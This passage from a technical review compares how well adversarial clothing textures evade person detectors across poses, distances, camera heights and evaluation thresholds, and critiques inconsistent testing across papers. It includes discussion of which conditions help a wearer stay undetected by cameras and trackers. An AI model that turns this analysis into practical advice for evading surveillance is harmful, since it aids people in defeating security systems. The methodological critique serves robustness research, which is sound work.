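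AdvCaT's results are harder to explain. Even after correction, it works better from the sides than from the front, whereas AdvTexture and Zhang and colleagues' clothes worked better from the front on real people. Its scores on the two sides also differ by 20 points, while random camouflage scores almost the same on both, so the layout of the print may matter. AdvCaT's ASR also varied widely with viewing angle in Wang and colleagues' physical test. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect in that test, so YOLOv5's failure to detect half of the side views probably comes from the rendered figure or the difficult backgrounds, not from people being harder to detect side-on.

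### Sitting, crouching and running

Xu and colleagues are among the few who report attack success rates for separate poses. They tested against YOLOv2 with the camera directly facing the person from 1 to 2 metres away, which removes most of the effect of angle and distance.

| Pose | ASR without the spline | ASR with the spline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27% | 53% | 26 points |
| Sitting | 26% | 32% | 6 points |
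| Running in place | 52% | 63% | 11 points |

Without the spline in training, the shirt did equally badly when the wearer crouched and when they sat. Training on warped patterns nearly doubled the attack success rate for crouching but hardly improved it for sitting, which Xu and colleagues attribute to occlusion. In another test, shirts trained with and without the spline could both fail when the wearer's hand hid a large part of the print. This fits the idea that training with a spline makes a pattern more robust to distortion but cannot make up for print that the camera no longer sees. A crouching wearer probably keeps more of the chest in view, though crumpled.

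Running in place gave the highest ASR of the three poses, even though it shakes the cloth more than sitting does. The runner stays upright and faces the camera, so the print remains visible. For a chest print, hiding the pattern therefore seems to reduce evasion more than moving the fabric does. This evidence is limited because Xu and colleagues do not say how many frames they filmed for each pose.

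They also filmed no one in ordinary clothes in these poses. Detectors may well miss crouching people more often than standing ones. If YOLOv2 missed 20% of people who crouched in ordinary clothes, the corrected figures for crouching would be 9% without the spline and 41% with it. The spline would then matter more than the published figures suggest, because a high baseline miss rate inflates the measured evasion of a weak pattern more than that of a strong one.

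Walking has a better control because YOLOv5 detected everyone wearing ordinary clothes in Huang and colleagues' test, so the results need no correction. Compared with standing, walking lowered the attack success rate of their clothes by 27 points and that of AdvTexture by 45. Both patterns cover most of the body, so these losses come mainly from moving limbs and cloth, though the changing view of a walking person may also contribute.

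Zhou and colleagues plotted the detector's confidence over a simulated walk of 327 frames, three times the length of their 109-frame training loop. Confidence stayed near zero for their own clothes. For AdvTexture it swung repeatedly between low and high values, although the pattern did fairly well on average. One sequence is weak evidence, but it suggests that changes in limb position, folds and viewing angle within a single stride can determine whether a pattern evades detection, an effect that a video of a standing person would not show.

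### Walking away

A person's height in the picture is inversely proportional to their distance from the camera. If someone 1.75 metres tall fills 300 pixels at 3 metres, each centimetre of cloth covers 1.7 pixels at that distance and only 0.6 at 9 metres. Stripes need at least two pixels from one stripe to the next to show up, so the finest visible stripes are about 1.2 cm apart at 3 metres and 3.5 cm apart at 9 metres. Finer detail merges into an even colour.

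Distances in metres are hard to compare between papers because a lens with twice the focal length makes a person at 6 metres look as large as one at 3 metres. The wearer's height in pixels would be a better measure.

Xu and colleagues' T-shirt worked well up to 4 metres, and they found that the camera could not see the pattern clearly beyond 7 metres. AdvTexture lost about two thirds of its ASR by 7 metres. Hu, Chu and colleagues report an ASR of more than 61.5% for AdvCaT at distances below 4 metres. The same clothes reached 85.94% at 3 metres, so the ASR varied by about 24 points within that range.

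Wang and colleagues varied the distance up to 9 metres in their digital test. The cells again show the ASR before and after correction.

| Distance | Random camouflage | AdvReal | AdvCaT | AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 16.8% | 82.7% → 79% | 65.2% → 58% | 95.9% → 95% |
| 4.5 m | 24.0% | 72.7% → 64% | 40.8% → 22% | 94.4% → 93% |
| 6.0 m | 30.1% | 54.9% → 35% | 42.0% → 17% | 93.0% → 90% |
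| 7.5 m | 30.1% | 43.3% → 19% | 33.5% → 5% | 71.8% → 60% |
| 9.0 m | 32.2% | 39.5% → 11% | 29.1% → −5% | 60.8% → 42% |

The uncorrected figures understate the losses because YOLOv5 misses more people at a distance whatever they wear. AdvTiles loses 35 points between 3 and 9 metres in the published figures and 53 in the corrected ones. AdvCaT does no better than random camouflage at 9 metres, though it seems to keep almost half its effect. AdvTiles loses little of its effect up to 6 metres and then drops quickly, perhaps because its tiles become too small to resolve at about that distance.

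Zhang and colleagues tested distance on real people with fewer other changes. The wearers walked towards the camera and then away from it, so it saw only their fronts and backs. The ASR against the undefended detector stayed high throughout. It dropped significantly with only two of the defences, local gradient smoothing and the defensive frame, especially beyond 6 metres. When the researchers averaged over all viewing angles instead, the ASR fell with distance for every defence except adversarial training and Jedi. Distance therefore lowers the ASR more when the camera also sees the wearer from the side. A small area of pattern may be enough to evade detection at close range but not when distance also blurs it, so adding losses measured separately for angle and distance could give the wrong total.

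The adversarially trained detector did worse as the wearer moved away. Zhang and colleagues think this is because it is poor at detecting small objects in general. If so, the attack success rate at long range includes people the detector would have missed in any clothes, and a control in ordinary clothes would have shown how many.

Two newer attacks focus on distance: *Full-distance evasion of pedestrian detectors in the physical world* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and *RFA-Tex* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a "range-flexible" texture. Wang and colleagues class the first as a patch and the second as a texture that covers more of the clothing, but they include neither in their comparison. The comparison therefore does not show whether a pattern made for long range would keep more of its effect at 9 metres than AdvTiles does. Such a pattern needs both fine shapes that work nearby and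 coarse shapes that still work after the fine ones have merged, all on the same shirt.

### Higher cameras

Surveillance cameras usually hang above head height, and the clothes became less effective when Wang and colleagues raised the virtual camera from 5 to 30 degrees above the horizontal. The share of images in which YOLOv5 missed the wearer fell from 98.8% to 88.9% for AdvTiles and from 47.0% to 15.1% for AdvCaT, which did slightly worse than random camouflage from 15 degrees upwards. The share for random camouflage also fell, from 24.3% to 16.4%, so in this range the detector finds people more easily from above.

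Zhou and colleagues tested steeper views, from 40 to 70 degrees, with simulated cloth and a camera 4 metres away, and found the opposite trend. The sequence-level attack success rate (SeqASR) of all four older patterns rises with each increase in angle, and Zhou and colleagues' own clothes also score higher at 70 degrees than at 40.

The rise in misses as the camera moves higher seems more likely to come from YOLOv3's trouble recognising people from steeply above than from a better view of the print. An upright shirt front appears at 77% of its height from 40 degrees but at only 34% from 70 degrees, and YOLOv3 presumably saw few pictures taken from steeply above in training. If so, each increase in camera angle would add misses that have nothing to do with the clothes.

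Without a control, the weakest pattern, FnFAttack, can serve as a rough substitute. It was designed to erase some detections and add false ones, and Zhou and colleagues trained it on a different detector. If it does not make people easier to detect, its SeqASR is an upper limit for the ordinary-clothes miss rate. The table uses this SeqASR as $b$.

| Camera elevation | FnFAttack | AdvGAN (a generated patch) | AdvCaT | AdvTexture | Zhou and colleagues' clothes |
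|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 7.3% | 22.5% → 16% | 21.0% → 15% | 67.1% → 65% | 87.2% → 86% |
| 50° | 22.6% | 38.5% → 21% | 40.3% → 23% | 80.6% → 75% | 97.3% → 97% |
| 60° | 31.8% | 43.3% → 17% | 43.8% → 18% | 83.5% → 76% | 96.9% → 95% |
| 70° | 52.5% | 59.4% → 15% | 58.2% → 12% | 91.7% → 83% | 95.7% → 91% |

AdvGAN and AdvCaT each gain 37 points between 40 and 70 degrees before the correction and nothing after it, so missing controls could explain their whole improvement. Missing controls do not explain all of AdvTexture's improvement, because it still gains 18 points after the correction. They also do not explain why Zhou and colleagues' clothes start low at 40 degrees. That angle may be at the edge of the range used in their training.

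The corrected values are lower bounds, since the real miss rate for ordinary clothes may be well below FnFAttack's. If FnFAttack does hide people from above, some of the gain is real. Chance is unlikely to explain FnFAttack's 45-point rise, because the standard error of its average, from 108 videos at each height, is only about 3 points at 70 degrees. Running the same simulated walk once in a plain shirt would settle the matter by measuring the miss rate for ordinary clothes.

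No paper tests one set of clothes at camera angles from eye level to 70 degrees. AdvTiles has results up to 30 degrees, and Zhou and colleagues tested their clothes from 40 degrees up, but the two studies used different detectors and simulated the human figure differently. A wearer who walks towards a camera on a pole passes through both ranges, because the camera looks down more steeply as they approach.

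### Telling the causes apart

A filmed turn or walk usually changes several things at once. When a wearer turns side-on, some of the print disappears, the rest looks narrower, and the person's outline changes. The tests in the next table come closest to changing only one thing at a time.

| What changes | Test | Result | What else may have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible print | Sliding a window off a flat patch | A single patch weakens steadily, AdvTexture hardly at all | Nothing, but there is no cloth |
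| Visible print | Covering a real T-shirt with a hand | Both shirts can fail when the hand covers a large part | The hand may crease the cloth |
| Print area | Putting UV-Attack's pattern on more body parts | 23% on the upper body, 84% with arms and thighs (Faster R-CNN) | Nothing obvious |
| Deformation | Four strengths of random warp on AdvCaT | Large loss when training had no warps, little loss with the texture warp | Warps resemble those in training |
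| Deformation | Denim, cotton and chiffon in simulation | At most 4 points of difference | Folds may be too alike |
| Image size | Rendering AdvTiles at 3 to 9 metres | 95% falls to 42% after correction | Detector misses more people, which the correction removes only roughly |
| Image size | Walking to and from a camera, front and back only | High ASR throughout on the undefended detector | Cloth moves, and the view steepens close to the camera |

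Most of these tests are digital. Hidden print and image size have at least one physical test each, but no physical test isolates deformation. Xu and colleagues' poses change both the folds and the visible area, and comparing a shirt trained with the spline to one trained without it changes the pattern, not the movement. Huang and colleagues' standing and walking figures come close to isolating deformation, but a walker's arms also cross the print.

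An easy way to isolate the effect of cloth movement would be to film someone standing still, arms slightly away from the body, while a fan moves their clothes. The camera angle, distance and pose would stay the same, so any increase in detections would come from the cloth and the shadows in its folds. The test would also need footage of the same person in ordinary clothes with the fan on, since a billowing shirt might hide a person's outline even without a pattern.

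## Why the same garment scores differently in different papers

Four teams have published attack success rates (ASR) for AdvCaT, from tests that have almost nothing in common except the pattern's name. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, which introduced the pattern, reports 85.94% on real people. Li and colleagues report 25%, Zhou and colleagues 40.8% and Wang and colleagues 73.6%.

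| | Hu, Chu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT's score | 85.94% | 25% | 40.8% | 73.6% |
| Test | Printed clothes on three actors | Presented as physical, probably digital | Simulated video | Rendered images |
| Detector | Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
| Pattern version | Made for Faster R-CNN, with both random warps | Rebuilt on another body model in one pose | Optimised on YOLOv3 with the original code | Unclear whether re-optimised for YOLOv5 |
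| Camera | 1.55 m high, 3 m away | Probably 0 to 30° above the horizontal | 40 to 70° above the horizontal, 4 m away | Varied distances, angles and heights |
| Movement | Turning slowly on the spot | 1,000 random poses | Walking | None |
| Confidence threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Not stated |
| IoU threshold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Not stated |

### What could account for the gaps

The introduction to Li and colleagues' paper lists 25% for AdvCaT next to the 85% that their own clothes reached on real people. However, the paper describes making and filming only their own clothes, and AdvCaT scored 25.50% in the paper's digital test. The 25% is therefore probably a digital result placed beside a physical one.

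Pose explains most of the drop. When Li and colleagues kept the figure in one pose, their copy of AdvCaT scored almost the same as the original had in its own digital tests. It scored 97.20% on Faster R-CNN (99.36% in the original paper), 92.20% on Mask R-CNN (92.22%), 67.50% on Deformable DETR (65.11%) and 28.50% on YOLOv3 (28.21%). This suggests that they rebuilt the pattern faithfully, at least for an upright figure. In 1,000 random poses, its score on Faster R-CNN fell to 25.50%. Li and colleagues also optimised a pattern of their own in one fixed pose, and it scored 25.40% in the same test. Since the two patterns are very different, their low scores seem to come from training on a single pose more than from anything particular to AdvCaT.

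The choice of detector cannot explain Zhou and colleagues' 40.8%, because they optimised AdvCaT on YOLOv3 and the original paper reports 94.53% for a YOLOv3 version in its digital test. Camera height is a more likely cause. In Wang and colleagues' test, AdvCaT did no better than random camouflage once the camera looked down at 15 degrees or more, and Zhou and colleagues' angles start at 40 degrees. AdvCaT also leaves the head bare, which matters more from above. Zhou and colleagues also use a lower confidence threshold, which reduces the pattern's score, and their figure walks in simulated cloth instead of standing still. They changed all of these conditions at once, so their test cannot show how much of the 54-point difference each one caused.

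Wang and colleagues probably re-optimised AdvCaT for YOLOv5. In the original paper, the version made for Faster R-CNN scored only 28.21% on YOLOv3 and 18.05% on YOLOv2, so 73.6% on YOLOv5 would be surprising without new training. Their human figure stands still and upright, as in the original test, which may be why their score comes closest to the original 85.94%.

Even so, the 73.6% depends heavily on the mix of images. Wang and colleagues also break down AdvCaT's score against YOLOv5 by distance, direction and camera height. Fourteen of those 15 scores are below 73.6%, and the lowest is 15.1%, so 73.6% is not typical of the conditions they list.

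### Where the detector's box has to be

A confident box does not count as a detection if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is too low, so a stricter IoU threshold can raise the ASR but not lower it.

Suppose a person's true box is $w$ wide and $h$ tall, and the detector draws a box twice as wide and twice as tall around it. The overlap is the whole of the true box, and the union is the whole of the large one:

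$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{wh}{2w\cdot 2h}=0.25$$

A box half as wide and half as tall as the true box, lying on the person's chest, has an IoU of 0.25. It counts as an evasion at a threshold of 0.5 and as a detection at 0.1, but a guard would see a box on the person either way. A box around only the head, an eighth as tall and a third as wide as the true box, has an IoU of about 0.04, which counts as an evasion even at 0.1.

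Hu, Chu and colleagues measured the effect on Faster R-CNN in a digital test. They repeated the older patches over the whole garment so that coverage would not affect the comparison.

| Pattern | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT | 95.18% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.52% |
| AdvTexture | 1.44% | 21.73% | 87.05% | 99.98% |
| Patch designed to look natural | 42.47% | 43.66% | 45.41% | 67.40% |
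| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 69.33% | 72.27% | 75.80% | 85.97% |
| Random camouflage | 1.02% | 1.02% | 1.04% | 1.10% |

AdvTexture beats AdvCaT at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but does worse than every other adversarial pattern at 0.1. The differences between its four scores give the share of images in each IoU range. The best confident box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.3 in 65% of images (87.05 minus 21.73), between 0.01 and 0.1 in 20%, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in 13%. Faster R-CNN failed to put any confident box on the wearer in only 1.44% of images. Hu, Chu and colleagues' example pictures show such boxes lying within the person. If most of them did, the typical box covered between a tenth and three tenths of the wearer. AdvTexture therefore made the detector misplace the box far more often than miss the person.

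An overlap threshold of 0.5 makes sense for photographs of crowds, where a box on one person often overlaps the next person and might otherwise count as a detection of both. Most clothing tests show only one wearer, so this reason doesn't apply. But a threshold of 0.01 counts a stray box that clips the corner of the true one as a detection. Hu, Chu and colleagues chose 0.1 for this reason, and Zhou and colleagues use the same value.

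The IoU threshold does not always change the score so much. In Zhou and colleagues' test on YOLOv3, AdvTexture scored 76.9% at a threshold of 0.01 and 82.3% at 0.5. Their own pattern rose from 87.3% to 96.3%, which they interpret to mean that the detector fails to locate the body even under stricter alignment. But by definition, no pattern's score can fall as the threshold rises. The 9-point rise means that in 9% of frames the detector had a confident box whose IoU lay between 0.01 and 0.5. A score that was equally high at both thresholds would be better for the wearer.

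AdvCaT's score changes little with the IoU threshold in every paper that reports it at several thresholds. It varies by 4 points in the original test, by 3 in Zhou and colleagues' and by 4 in Li and colleagues' on Faster R-CNN. The threshold therefore explains almost none of the gap between 25% and 86%, although it can reverse a comparison between AdvCaT and AdvTexture.

### How confident the detector has to be

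The confidence threshold works in the same direction. Suppose the detector's best box on the wearer has a confidence of 0.15, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 in five frames. If the ASR is the share of frames in which this confidence is below the threshold, it is 40% at a threshold of 0.3 and 60% at 0.5.

| Threshold | Frames below it | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Zhou and colleagues) | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.5 (Hu, Chu and colleagues, Li and colleagues) | 3 of 5 | 60% |
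| 0.7 (Xu and colleagues) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Mean over 0.1, 0.2, … 0.9 (the AdvTexture paper) | 24 of 45 | 53% |

These frames are invented, but each threshold comes from a real paper, and the shirt is the same in every row. The choice of threshold matters most for patterns that leave the detector's confidence at intermediate values, and hardly affects those that push it close to zero.

Xu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 because both of their detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothes there. The appendix to *Adversarial T-shirt* plots each detector's detection rate for normal clothes and for the adversarial shirt at thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80. Both rates are useful because a higher threshold helps the shirt but also makes the detector miss more people who are not trying to hide. The plot stops at 0.50, so it can't be used to convert their 57% into a score at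 Zhou and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, though that score could only be lower.

Each detector learns its own scale of confidence, so a threshold of 0.5 may be strict for one and lenient for another. When Li and colleagues varied the threshold on footage of their printed clothes, the ASR stayed steady on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Deformable DETR but changed noticeably on RetinaNet, FCOS and YOLOv8. Choosing thresholds as Xu and colleagues do makes results more comparable than using a fixed number. A tester could set each detector to the threshold at which it finds, say, 97% of people in ordinary clothes in the same footage, and report the ASR there.

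### Frames against videos

Zhou and colleagues' clothes went undetected in 86.2% of physical frames on average. It is tempting to conclude that a wearer could usually cross a camera's view unseen. If each frame were an independent draw, the chance of staying undetected in ten of them would be

$$0.862^{10}\approx 0.23$$

and Zhou and colleagues' clips are much longer than ten frames. They run for about three seconds at 60 frames per second, or 180 frames, for which the same calculation gives about 2.5 in a trillion. Yet the non-detection rate (NDR), the share of clips in which no frame gives the wearer away, was 39.6%, or 19 of 48.

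Consecutive frames are therefore far from independent, as expected for frames 1/60 of a second apart. If they were independent, an evasion rate of 86.2% per frame would give an NDR of 39.6% for clips of only about six frames. Failed evasions cluster at particular moments of a stride or in particular clips, such as those filmed from an unfavourable direction. The true share of clips without a detection may be higher than 39.6%, because the NDR also requires the IoU to stay low throughout. A clip in which the detector always has a well-placed box with a confidence of 0.2 fails the NDR test, although every frame in it counts as an evasion.

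The two kinds of bunching would give different results on longer videos. If failures happen at random moments, a ten-second clip of the same kind would pass the NDR test only about 5% of the time. If they depend on the camera's direction relative to the wearer, someone walking steadily in a good direction might stay hidden for much longer. Zhou and colleagues filmed from 12 directions but do not give the NDR for each, so their results fit both explanations. An NDR also can't be interpreted without the length of the clip.

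For software that tracks a person from frame to frame, the pattern of missed detections matters as much as their number, because such software usually starts a track only after several detections in a row and keeps it for a while after the last one. If the detector finds the wearer in 25 of a clip's 180 frames, the ASR is 86%, whether or not those 25 frames are consecutive.

- If the 25 detections are evenly spaced, one comes about every 0.12 seconds. A program that demands three in a row never starts a track, but if it was already following the person, it gets a reminder often enough to continue.
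- If the 25 detections are consecutive, the program has 0.4 seconds in which to start a track. The wearer is then invisible for the other 2.6 seconds, perhaps long enough for the program to drop the track and treat the person as somebody new on their return.

A wearer who enters the view undetected would prefer the first case, and one the camera has already detected would prefer the second. Zhou and colleagues' clips resemble the second in that detections cluster, but the paper does not say whether the detections within a clip form one long run. Reporting the longest runs of detected and undetected frames would show whether they do.

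In the same results, Zhou and colleagues give the physical rate as 86.2 ± 9.5. The 9.5 is too small to be the usual standard deviation between clips. Since 19 clips score 100%, the other 29 must average 77%, which puts that standard deviation at 11 points or more. The 9.5 must refer to something else, perhaps the spread between groups of clips, so it doesn't give the range in which a single clip is likely to fall.

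### Few wearers, and rivals tested by rivals

Three actors wore AdvCaT, all aged 25 to 27 and, judging by their heights, similar in build. Three people wore AdvTexture, two men wore Zhang and colleagues' clothes, and Xu and colleagues recruited two women and three men for their tests of pose and angle. Li and colleagues used five people but had adapted the pattern to them beforehand. Zhou and colleagues report the number of videos but not the number of wearers.

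Taking more frames of the same people does not make up for testing few wearers. Suppose a garment fails on three in ten people, perhaps because it hangs differently on them. A test with three randomly chosen wearers would miss the problem in 34% of cases ($0.7^3$), however many frames it included. With five wearers the figure is 17%, and with ten it is 3%. Researchers also rarely choose wearers at random. The wearers tend to be young and close at hand, and the garment is often made to fit them.

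Nearly all the headline scores also come from the detector the team optimised its pattern against, but someone wearing the clothes past an unknown camera may face a different one. A version of AdvTiles made for YOLOv8 scored 97.2% on FCOS but 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26, all in digital tests. Papers can also be unclear about which detector they used. Li and colleagues cite the paper on Fast R-CNN, an older model, in their main text but write Faster R-CNN in their appendix.

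The strongest reason for caution about the re-tests is that a team almost always tests rival patterns to show that its own is better. This need not involve bad faith. Each team designs its pattern for the conditions it considers important, then tests rival patterns under those conditions, for which they were not designed. Zhou and colleagues say that they kept the original settings of earlier methods "to ensure fairness". But AdvCaT's original settings suit a camera at about head height, so keeping them puts it at a disadvantage at 40 to 70 degrees. A fairer test would have optimised AdvCaT again with the raised cameras. Xu and colleagues came closer to this in 2020, when they re-ran Thys and colleagues' code on their own training videos.

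Comparing the same two patterns across papers shows how much the tester's set-up can decide.

| Test | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| Hu, Chu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, one pose | 22.54% | 97.20% |
| Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, random poses | 6.75% | 25.50% |
| Li and colleagues, YOLOv3, one pose | 45.89% | 93.18% |
| Li and colleagues, YOLOv3, random poses | 8.40% | 23.40% |
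| Zhou and colleagues, YOLOv3, walking, raised cameras | 80.7% | 40.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, YOLOv5, AdvTexture repeated | 96.9% | 73.6% |

All are digital results, and all but the last use an IoU threshold of 0.1. AdvCaT does better in the first five comparisons and worse in the other two. The choice of detector cannot fully explain this, because the order reverses even within the YOLOv3 results. Zhou and colleagues used a lower confidence threshold, which should have made AdvTexture's score worse, but it was ten times better than in Li and colleagues' random poses.

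The size of the pattern's repeats in the image is one plausible cause. The original AdvTexture clothes worked on YOLOv3 only after the researchers shrank every frame by half, so the same fabric may work well on a small figure and badly on a large one. Zhou and colleagues' figure stands 4 metres from the camera in a picture 416 pixels wide, and Li and colleagues may have drawn theirs larger. Neither paper gives the height of the figure in pixels or the size of one repeat on the cloth, and either number would help to show whether size explains the difference. The two teams may also have put the texture on the body in different ways.

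### What would make the scores comparable

Teams could help most by publishing the detector's raw output, meaning the position and confidence of every person box in every test frame, along with the true boxes. Anyone could then compute the ASR at any confidence or IoU threshold, the NDR for clips of any length and the longest undetected run. The file would be small, since Zhou and colleagues' whole physical ablation comes to about 35,000 frames with a few boxes in each. The file should include the same people making the same movements in ordinary clothes, which is the control needed for the correction in the previous section.

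A paper's figures for camera position need to be consistent with each other. For their physical test, Zhou and colleagues give a camera elevation of 65 degrees, plus or minus 10, a camera height of 2.5 to 3 metres and a starting distance of 3 metres. At that distance, the camera looks down at the middle of an adult's body at only about 28 to 44 degrees. The angle reaches 65 degrees only when the wearer is within about a metre of the point directly below the camera. Either the wearers walked almost under the camera or Zhou and colleagues measured the angle in some other way. Reporting the wearer's height in pixels in each frame would avoid much of this confusion, since it combines the effects of distance, lens and image size.

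Some differences between papers come from the garments themselves, and better record-keeping would not remove them. To address those, a team would have to publish the full-size print file, the sewing pattern and the exact detector weights used in the optimisation, so that other teams could sew the original clothes instead of rebuilding the method from its description. Two teams could then film each other's garments on the same walkers, using cameras that neither had chosen to suit its own pattern.
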